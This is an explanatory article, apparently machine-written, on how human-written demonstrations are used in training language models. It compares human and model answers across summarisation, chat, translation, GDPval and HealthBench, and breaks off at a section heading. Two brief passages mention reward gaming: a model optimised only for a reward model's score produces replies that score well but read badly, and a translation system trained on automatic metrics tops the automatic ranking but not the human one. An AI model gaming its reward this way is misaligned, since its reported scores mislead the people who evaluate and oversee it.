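# The Role of Human Demonstrations When AI Models Write Better Answers

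## What human demonstrations are and how they are used in training

In machine learning, a demonstration is an answer or a sequence of actions that a person produces to show a model how to do a task. For example, an engineer might guide a robot arm through picking up a cup, or a contractor might read a customer's question and write the reply a good assistant would give. Written demonstrations like the contractor's first turned language models, which are programs that predict text, into chat assistants. This process is called post-training, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats imitation of example answers as the foundation of this process.

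Models have improved a great deal since then, and on many tasks judges now prefer a model's answer to a person's. Whether people should keep writing answers for models depends on what those answers contributed, which depends on how training uses them.

### What a worker can produce from one prompt

Suppose a tenant who shares a flat with two friends types, "My lease says the tenants are jointly and severally liable for the rent. What does that mean for me?" A company that wants its model to handle such questions can pay a worker to do several things with this prompt.

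The worker can write a demonstration, which is a whole reply composed without using anything the model has generated: "If one of your flatmates stops paying, the landlord can demand the full rent from you, not just your third. You could then try to get the money back from your flatmate." *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which classifies the ways people teach learning systems, lists demonstrations as absolute feedback because they don't draw on the model's output. It also notes that they almost always cover a whole episode of behaviour, whereas a correction covers a few steps.

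Alternatively, the company shows the worker two replies that the model generated. Reply A wrongly tells the tenant that each flatmate owes only a third. Reply B is correct but full of legal terms. The worker marks B as better and writes nothing. Preference data consists of records like this one, which show which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge found better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as defining features that the person only observes and that the judgement is relative. Because the judgement is relative, the worker's choice doesn't show whether B is a good answer.

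To make a correction, the worker fixes the false sentence in reply A. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that improves the original, even if the result isn't the best possible.

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a particular prompt. Here it might require the reply to state that the landlord can claim the full rent from any one tenant, mention the right to recover money from the others, and avoid unexplained legal terms. The worker or another model can then check any number of replies against the list, and the criteria can carry different weights.

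Finally, a reference answer is a stored answer against which someone scores a model's output. The same text can also be a demonstration if the model is trained to copy it. A reference answer can also help create a rubric. Lambert reprints a prompt that has a model turn a question and its reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted items, with negative weights for common mistakes.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) covers demonstrations, preferences and corrections with a single formula. It treats whatever the person does as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, and supposes that people pick better options more often:

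$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is how good the option is by the person's own standards, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person's choices follow those standards. For a preference, $C$ contains the two answers being compared. For a demonstration, it contains every possible answer, so the formula treats a written reply as evidence that few other replies would have been much better. A demonstration is therefore very informative if workers can write the answer they would most like to read. If they can't, the inference is wrong, but their preferences may still be reliable, since many people who couldn't write a clear account of a lease can tell which of two accounts is clearer.

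### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Before using demonstrations, a developer pretrains the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters so that it assigns high probability to each token given the ones before it. The resulting base model has learned a lot of information but tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained assistant, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

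Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step from one to the other. It trains the pretrained model to give high probability to a set of example answers. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the answer that a person wrote, the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Each term looks at one token of the written answer and at the probability the model gave it, with the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer in view. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, and a token the model was certain of adds nothing. The sum is the negative log-probability of the whole written answer. Minimising it makes the model more likely to produce that answer, token by token, when it meets that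 prompt or one like it. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers leave out the tokens of the prompt, since the aim is to produce replies and not to predict users' questions.

Over a whole dataset, the loss is lowest when the model produces each continuation as often as the writers do. This follows from an identity that Lambert gives for any model trained to match a fixed source of text. The average loss equals the entropy of the source, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between source and model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the source is a team of human writers, the target is therefore the writers' distribution of answers, including their mistakes. The formula has no term for quality, so if the worker had told the tenant that he owes only his third, training would have pushed the model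 towards that error.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Developers instead use preference data to train a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. The usual version assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$: $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, a judge is equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores 2 points higher, about 88 judges in 100 would choose it. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the recorded choices.

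During the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant model generates replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Nobody supplies an answer to copy at this stage. Lambert points out that SFT teaches a specific response one token at a time, whereas this procedure works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

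### InstructGPT as the template

OpenAI combined these pieces in InstructGPT, whose three-stage recipe became standard around the time of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

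The researchers chose the contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers checked how well the results agreed with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75%. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded on a seven-point scale, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The test did not measure knowledge of law, medicine or any other field. Of the nineteen contractors who answered an anonymous survey, roughly three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Most had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. A contractor given the lease question would have answered it as an educated layperson.

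The three stages drew on different people for different things:

| Stage | Training prompts written by contractors | Training prompts from customers | What people supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The count in the first row overstates how much people wrote. Many of the contractors' prompts consisted of an instruction with several solved examples, and the researchers turned one instruction into multiple training items by sampling different sets of examples. The demonstrations were also short. Those for contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, with a median of 18 (perhaps a dozen words), and those for customers' prompts averaged 88. Rankings gave more data for the effort, because a ranking of nine outputs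 yields 36 pairs.

Demonstrations came first for practical reasons. Ranking is useful only when the outputs are worth comparing, and GPT-3 did not reliably reply to instructions. Customers seldom sent it plain instructions because they had learned not to expect replies. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to ask the contractors to write prompts as well as answers, then trained a first model on this material and released it for testing in early 2021. The instructions customers typed into that model became the main source of prompts for the later stages. Most of the outputs that contractors ranked also came from models trained on demonstrations alone.

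The demonstrations kept an influence on the last stage too. Reinforcement learning began from a model fine-tuned on them, and for each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ it maximised

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty that grows as the new model, $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$, gives a reply a higher probability than the demonstration-trained model, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$, does. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used 0.02. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained only to maximize its score will produce replies that score well but read badly. In the version they called InstructGPT, the researchers also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text to keep the model from getting worse on older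 language benchmarks.

Demonstrations also set the zero point of the reward model's scale. Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so the researchers could shift all the scores by a constant, and they chose the shift that gave the contractors' demonstrations an average score of 0. A reply with a positive score therefore scored higher than the average human answer, and nothing in the third stage prevented the language model from producing such replies.

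Contractors then compared the models' answers and preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred it to the model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. The comparison did not include the contractors' own writing, but it shows that imitation left room for improvement that the same group of people could recognise. Even while the model was training on demonstrations, closeness to what people wrote stopped being the best measure of what people liked. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model began to get worse at predicting written answers it had not seen, but human ratings of its replies kept rising. The researchers therefore continued for 16 passes and picked the final version by reward score.

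### The assumption behind the design

The first stage makes sense if people write better answers than the model does. Research on learning from feedback usually assumes that they do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* states the general assumption that demonstrations are optimal by the person's own internal standard. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer guide to a service the company is now winding down, reflects the same idea when it describes the examples as often being human-generated "ground truth".

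The assumption that people could write better answers than the model was easy to defend for GPT-3. In one example that Ouyang and colleagues chose to illustrate mistakes, someone asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 replied that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, since pumpkins are strong magnets. Any of the 40 contractors could have written a better answer in one sentence. The second stage was less demanding because they only had to recognise the better of several answers. It could keep working even when they could no longer write a better answer themselves.

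Lambert writes that developers at first assumed only people could write responses good enough to train on, and that this assumption "rapidly broke down" as models improved, within a year or two of the first chat systems. They kept the fine-tuning step but changed its data. InstructGPT used on the order of 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, whereas Tülu 3 in 2024 used about a million, mostly written by other models. The following sections examine what human answers can still contribute now that people are no longer the only source of suitable responses.

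## Evidence that crowd-written answers are worse than model answers

The contractors who tested InstructGPT compared one model's answers with another's. Other researchers have had judges compare model answers with human writing, and the judges have often preferred the model's answer.

### What "worse than the model" means

Take $n$ prompts, each with one answer from a person and one from a model, and a judge who compares the two. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the model's answer to prompt $i$, 0 if the judge prefers the person's, and ½ for a tie. The model's win rate is

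$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

For that judge and those prompts, the human answers are worse than the model's if $W$ is more than one half.

Under this definition, the win rate $W$ depends on who judges the answers. A tenant who compares two replies about a lease may pick the more readable one and miss that it gets the liability wrong, while a housing lawyer would notice at once. $W$ also compares the model with a pool of writers, not with the best of them. If ten people answer every prompt, and the model's answers always beat the same seven and lose to the other three, $W$ is 70%, but a company that employed only those three would still get better answers from them than from the model.

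Length can also affect comparisons. Longer answers usually cover more, so a model that has learned to write at length can win even if its answers are no better than human answers of the same length. Because $W$ is an average over questions, a model can score above one half by winning on common questions while losing on nearly all the hard ones. $W$ also ignores how much better the winning answer is, so it can stay below one half even when the few human answers that lose are terrible.

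### Summaries

One of the first clear results came from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied an early form of the InstructGPT training method to posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long and used those summaries as the demonstrations. Hired labellers supplied the preference data.

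Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. The model had been trained on human preferences as well as on the users' summaries. A model ten times as large had been trained only to imitate the users' summaries. The same labellers, judging the same kind of post, preferred its summaries 43% of the time, so they still favoured the users' summaries over the larger model's.

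A 6.7-billion-parameter version did better still, but the trained models also wrote longer summaries than people did. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices, using the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols, it amounts to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(a_A - a_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

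where $a_A$ and $a_B$ stand for the quality of the two sources, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths, and $\gamma$ measures how much labellers reward length. If the lengths are equal the last term is zero, and what remains is an estimate of the win rate between summaries of the same length. The correction cost the models about 5 percentage points and left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%.

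The comparison favours the model in one respect, though, because the model learned from the choices of labellers whom the researchers had trained to ask how well a summary conveys a post to somebody who can't read it. The Reddit users had never seen those instructions, and their readers had the whole post in front of them. A fairer comparison would have used summaries written to the labellers' standard, but Stiennon and colleagues judged it too expensive to collect enough of them.

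A mismatch of purpose also explains the researchers' odder result on CNN/DM, a standard collection of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, giving the reference summaries an average of 5.54 and a "summary" made of the article's first three sentences 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer, at 475 characters against 314, and each extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of about 0.34 points. Cutting them to the references' length would therefore have lowered their score by roughly 0.55 points to 5.68, still slightly ahead of the references.

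The researchers suspected a labelling error and checked 143 of the comparisons themselves. The labeller had preferred the article's opening sentences by 3 points or more in 20 of them, and the reference by a similar margin in 7. Of the 20 losing references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't in it. CNN/DM's references are the "highlights" that the news sites printed beside their stories, often for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. Zhang and colleagues later commissioned new news summaries from freelance writers for this reason. The CNN/DM result is good evidence that those references are poor examples to copy, but only weak evidence about how well people can summarise.

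### Chat replies

Anthropic ran a test that more closely resembled writing demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired writers through Upwork based on their earlier work and reviews, showed them some examples, and asked them to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's final reply from each conversation and had their models write replacements. Crowd workers from a separate pool then ranked the writer's reply against the models' replies.

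A model produces a different reply each time it runs, so the researchers generated 17, ranked them with their own reward model, and entered the median. Entering the best reply would have tested the model together with a selection step that ordinary users didn't get. The median is closer to what a user would typically see, although it also excludes the model's worst replies.

Crowd workers preferred answers from the model trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers' answers 56% of the time. For a model trained only to be helpful, the figure was 51%, which is practically a tie. The gap between the two models didn't fit their ranking in Bai and colleagues' other tests, presumably because the writers' prompts differed from what crowd workers usually asked.

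Some of the writers' replies were poor. When asked to explain fracking, one writer first admits to not knowing exactly how it works, then lists harms. The model's reply describes injecting fluid into the ground and gives the arguments on both sides. But the writers had also chosen the questions, and Bai and colleagues thought many of these were "softball questions" that suit a model. They expected they could find plenty of prompts on which people would win. They also include an exchange about the origin of the word "gaol" in which the model makes small mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to catch. Crowd workers don't penalise errors they can't see, so the 56% figure may overstate how often the model's reply was better.

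These margins are small, and by 2022 the evidence showed at most that a model could write about as well as a hired generalist on easy prompts. A year later, Meta's Llama 2 team said much the same about its own annotators.

### Translation and the references that lost to GPT-4

Translation offers far more comparisons, because researchers have human translations of the same sentences in many languages. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) asked whether the human translations in FLORES-200, a widely used dataset, deserved to be treated as the gold standard. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, translate 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and five other languages (German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian).

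The judges were two reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. These are models that learned from human ratings of translations, and here they scored each translation from the source sentence alone, without a stored human answer. That let Xu and colleagues score the human references in the same way as the models' output:

| Translation | KIWI-XXL score | Beats the reference | XCOMET score | Beats the reference |
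|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English: reference | 85.31 | – | 88.82 | – |
| Into English: ALMA | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| Into English: GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| Out of English: reference | 87.85 | – | 94.42 | – |
| Out of English: ALMA | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| Out of English: GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

The 79% figure is the one often quoted, but by the other metric, the same GPT-4 translations beat the same references only 54% of the time. When GPT-4 translated out of English, the references scored higher on average by both metrics.

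Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Chinese sentence about Haiti. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4 wrote that Martelly had been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time in four years, and ALMA's version was similar. Xu and colleagues consider the reference flawed because it gives only the abbreviation, while the Chinese sentence includes the full name.

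The FLORES sentences began as English text on Wikimedia sites, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. The English "reference" in this example is therefore the original sentence, and it is correct. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and this was the fifth such council formed under him; nobody selected him for the council. The Chinese translator misread the English, and both models faithfully translated the mistake. A metric that compares only the Chinese sentence with the English one can't detect the error.

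The origin of the dataset probably also explains part of the difference between the two directions. For translation into English, the models' output was compared with original English sentences, so a detail that a translator had added to the foreign version counted against the English original. The human versions were competitive in the other direction, where they were actual translations.

### Training on the better translation

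Xu and colleagues concluded that a model shouldn't simply copy references, and they built their training data accordingly. They collected three translations of each source sentence: the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. They averaged the two metrics' scores, labelled the highest-scoring translation as preferred ($y_w$) and the lowest as dispreferred ($y_l$), and dropped the middle one. The share of human references in the resulting data ranged from 17% for German to 27% for Czech.

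They then trained ALMA further by minimising

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to translation $y$ of sentence $x$, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The first term shrinks as the model makes the preferred translation more probable relative to the dispreferred one. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred translation, and it stops the model from drifting away from good translations while it learns to avoid worse ones. The first term is a simplification of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model but has to keep a frozen copy of a model in memory for comparison. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) does without the copy.

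The training used about 22,000 sentence pairs and changed 12 million parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model's size. On test sentences from two earlier translation contests, the average scores were:

| System | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
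| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| ALMA + SFT on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| ALMA + DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| ALMA + CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

Training ALMA to imitate the best of three translations improved its translations into English but slightly worsened those out of English. Training it to also favor that translation over a worse one improved both, and made it better than GPT-4 at translating out of English. The worse translation also had to be good. Replacing it with a copy of the preferred translation that had words deleted and swapped lowered the KIWI-XXL score out of English from 85.74 to 83.13.

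Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the training data and grade the result, so the model might only have learned to score well on those metrics. When they retrained it on data chosen with one metric, scores on the other rose by about as much. They also had four bilingual speakers rate translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 before the training to 5.16 after. This supports the training method but isn't direct evidence about the references, because the speakers rated translations from two versions of ALMA and none by humans.

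### Human judges and newer systems

At the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), annotators score a human reference translation alongside the competing systems. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reexamined the contests in which annotators marked and classified every error. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first for five of the six language pairs. In 2024, no human reference came first for any of the three pairs. The reference ranked second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, while the two references for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. The two German ranks also show how much the result can depend on which translator a company hires. Depending on the language pair, annotators marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the references' segments.

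Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available. The 2025 contest gives a more mixed picture. As Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the organisers deliberately chose harder texts where they had enough material, and used only texts written originally in the source language, which avoids the trouble with FLORES. Professional agencies, not crowd workers, wrote the references. For most language pairs, bilingual annotators marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100:

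| Language pair | Human reference | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
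| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in eleven of these rows. Two more pairs used a different scale. The human reference came first for Japanese to Chinese and tied for first with two systems for English to Korean. Overall, the human reference was in the top group for 6 of 15 pairs. The systems' wins don't depend on the size of the language in any simple way, since the human reference won in Japanese and lost in Bhojpuri.

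These are average scores, not win rates, but they measure nearly the same thing, and the comparison is harder for models than one against crowd workers would be. In nine of the 15 pairs, at least one system beat a paid professional on texts that the organisers had mostly picked for difficulty. Better models have since replaced the ones in this contest, so people would probably lead in fewer pairs today. Kocmi and colleagues point out that agencies check such references less thoroughly than sworn or published translations.

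Descriptions of images show a similar change. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 votes between pairs of detailed captions written by 14 models and by people. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched or beat the people, and its captions were also the closest to theirs in length. The human captions came from DOCCI, a dataset of long, careful descriptions, so they were much harder to beat than the ten-word captions in older datasets. The judges were graduate students in language processing, four of whom co-wrote the paper, and they spent an average of 142 seconds on each pair. They were told to penalize invented objects severely and, between captions of similar quality, to mark down one that was noticeably too long.

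Most of the open models in the test did worse than people, and even the strong ones did poorly on some things, such as unusual scenes and the time on a clock face. In one image, a dog holds a stick while a kitten leaps at its face. The model Qwen2-VL-72B described the kitten as standing on its hind legs and reaching for the stick, and the judge chose the human caption, which described the leap correctly. Human writers sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o included.

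### Whether the judges favour machine-written text

Many published win rates come from automatic judges, and there is good reason to suspect that they favour text from models like themselves or models trained to please them. For example, the organisers of the 2025 translation contest first ranked the systems with a mixture of automatic metrics and LLM judges (language models that score answers). Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own outputs.

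Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system trained using an automatic metric and an LLM judge as the training signal, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one. Human annotators put it in the top group for only three pairs: English to Korean, English to Italian and Czech to Ukrainian. They gave it 63.2 out of 100 for English to Icelandic, where the human reference got 87.5, and 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic, where the reference got 78.5. Systems in that contest tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and a metric without information about the intended variety would probably not detect this.

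Automatic judges can also underrate human writing. Two LLM judges gave the human-written Icelandic references one of the lowest average scores of any language, although human annotators rated them ten points above the best system. Command A, which its developers hadn't optimised for Icelandic, scored them 15 points lower than the other judge.

So Xu and colleagues' 79% deserves little weight on its own. The wider finding doesn't depend on it, because people judged the Reddit summaries, chat replies, image captions and the translations in the final WMT rankings. Human judges have faults too. When several annotators scored the same English-to-Chinese translations in 2025, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23. The human reference for Maasai scored below 10 out of 100, which may reflect the annotation or that particular translation more than Maasai translators in general.

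Counting errors can also miss what a good writer adds. A researcher with translation experience re-examined 40 of the English-to-Serbian documents and marked passages that departed from the English wording and sounded completely natural in Serbian. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and around 3.5% in Gemini's, but 1% or less in most of the other systems'. The official scores may have underrated the human translator, but Gemini's translation was clearly better overall in the second assessment too.

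### Choosing answer by answer

A win rate of 79% means that about a fifth of the human answers were at least as good as the model's. A developer who throws out all the human answers loses those, and one who keeps them all keeps the other four-fifths. It is better to compare the two answers to each prompt and keep the winner. If $h$ is the score of the human answer and $m$ that of the model's, the average score of the selected answers is

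$$\mathbb{E}[\max(h, m)] = \mathbb{E}[m] + \mathbb{E}[\max(h - m, 0)]$$

The last term can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the human answer is better on some prompts. If the human answer is better on 21 prompts in 100, by 5 points on average, selection adds about one point to the model's average. Selection adds the most when the two sources are about equally good but fail on different prompts, as GPT-4 and the human translators may have done when translating out of English.

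The formula assumes that the judge's scores are right. If they are noisy, some selected answers will be ones the judge overrated, and a biased judge will systematically pass over good human answers. In the 2025 translation contest, where people gave the scores, most segments had at least one system translation that scored 90 or more, but even the best single system often scored lower.

Translations that usually score below the references can still be worth including in training. ALMA's translations out of English beat the references less than half the time by either metric, but when Xu and colleagues left them out of the three-way comparison and retrained the model, its translations in that direction became notably worse.

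## Whether experts still write better answers than models

Most of the people who lost to models in those comparisons, such as the Reddit users and the freelance chat writers, weren't experts at the task. The professional translators in the 2025 WMT contest did better, at least in some languages. So the finding might apply only to quick work by generalists.

Crowd demonstrations come from generalists who follow instructions well and usually spend minutes on an answer. Expert demonstrations come from people who do the task for a living and have the time and tools that the job normally allows. A model that beats crowd workers may therefore do so only because they worked quickly. A fair test of human ability has to use experts and give them their normal time and tools, and OpenAI has published two such tests.

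### GDPval

The first test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses tasks that professionals made from their own work. The researchers chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors.

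Contributors needed at least four years in the occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the expert's finished work. In an example on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn written steps and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to booking the club's guest houses. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them. Half of those take an expert five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

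Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the results without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each result. They didn't edit the models' style, so some graders may have guessed which results came from a model, especially since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

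OpenAI reports the share of comparisons in which graders found the model's work better than the expert's or as good. GPT-4o's score comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and the April 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026):

| Model | Score published | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
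| Best model on the conference poster | 2026 | about 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Several generations of models have come out since, so the best current score is probably higher.

These figures count ties in the model's favour, so they are higher than the win rate $W$ defined earlier, which counts a tie as half a win. If $s$ is the share of wins or ties and $t$ the share of ties alone, then $W = s - t/2$. Experts won 52.4% of the comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1, so it was behind them regardless of the number of ties. They won 15.1% of the comparisons with GPT-5.5, so its $W$ is above one half unless about 70% or more of all the comparisons were ties, and models therefore overtook the experts within about seven months.

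A competitor's model came first in OpenAI's original results, which eases the natural suspicion of a company that tests its own models. Disagreement among the graders is a better reason for caution, since two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and these experts preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. They described it as bad or catastrophic in about 29% (catastrophic in 3%), and in most of the rest they called it usable but weaker than the original expert's work.

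Appearance also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout. GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions, but when it lost, formatting was the main reason. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told GPT-5 to inspect its files as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat formatting can earn a model points even if the content is no better, since the 2025 models did much worse on plain text than on slides and spreadsheets. That may be right, but the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, which could explain some of the gap.

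### HealthBench Professional

The second test, HealthBench Professional, covers only medicine. OpenAI released it in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot with medical search and reusable document templates. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides, describes how OpenAI built the benchmark. Physicians held conversations with a chatbot, some as part of their ordinary work and some to try to make it fail. OpenAI selected 525 of 15,079 candidate conversations and included difficult ones at about 3.5 times their natural rate.

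For each conversation, a physician in the relevant specialty wrote the reply that the clinician should have received. These physicians had no time limit and could use the internet and medical databases, but not AI. They had far more help than crowd workers, and probably more time than most doctors have to answer a colleague's question.

A physician also wrote a rubric for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe advice and other harmful behaviour. GPT-5.4 then checked each reply against the criteria one by one. Long replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. The rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) amount to

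$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where $s$ is the unadjusted score on a scale of 0 to 100 and $L$ is the reply's length in characters. GPT-5.4 scored 51.9 with replies averaging 3,308 characters, so it loses 3.8 points and ends up at 48.1. A physician who writes 1,000 characters gains 2.9.

The overall scores below appear in an OpenAI chart that accompanies The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and OpenAI's system card has the same 48.1 for GPT-5.4. The breakdown is OpenMFM's:

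| Type of request | Share of conversations | Physicians | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment | 49% | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 27% | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 15% | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All conversations | 100% | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

Both the physicians and the model score low because many of the conversations are unusually hard, so a score of 43.7 doesn't mean doctors get most questions wrong. Newer models reach this level without the special version. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 60.5.

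The 15-point gap between the physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians comes largely from documentation, where physicians scored 32.1 on work that many of them do every day. GPT-5.4 alone scored only slightly higher on documentation, but the clinical version scored almost 30 points more than GPT-5.4. Both use the same underlying model, so much better medical ability can't explain the gain. The clinical version may have supplied information about what such documents should contain, which might have helped the physicians too. GPT-5.4 alone beat the physicians by 4.4 points overall, which is the better estimate of how the model compares with them.

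### Whether the scoring favours the model

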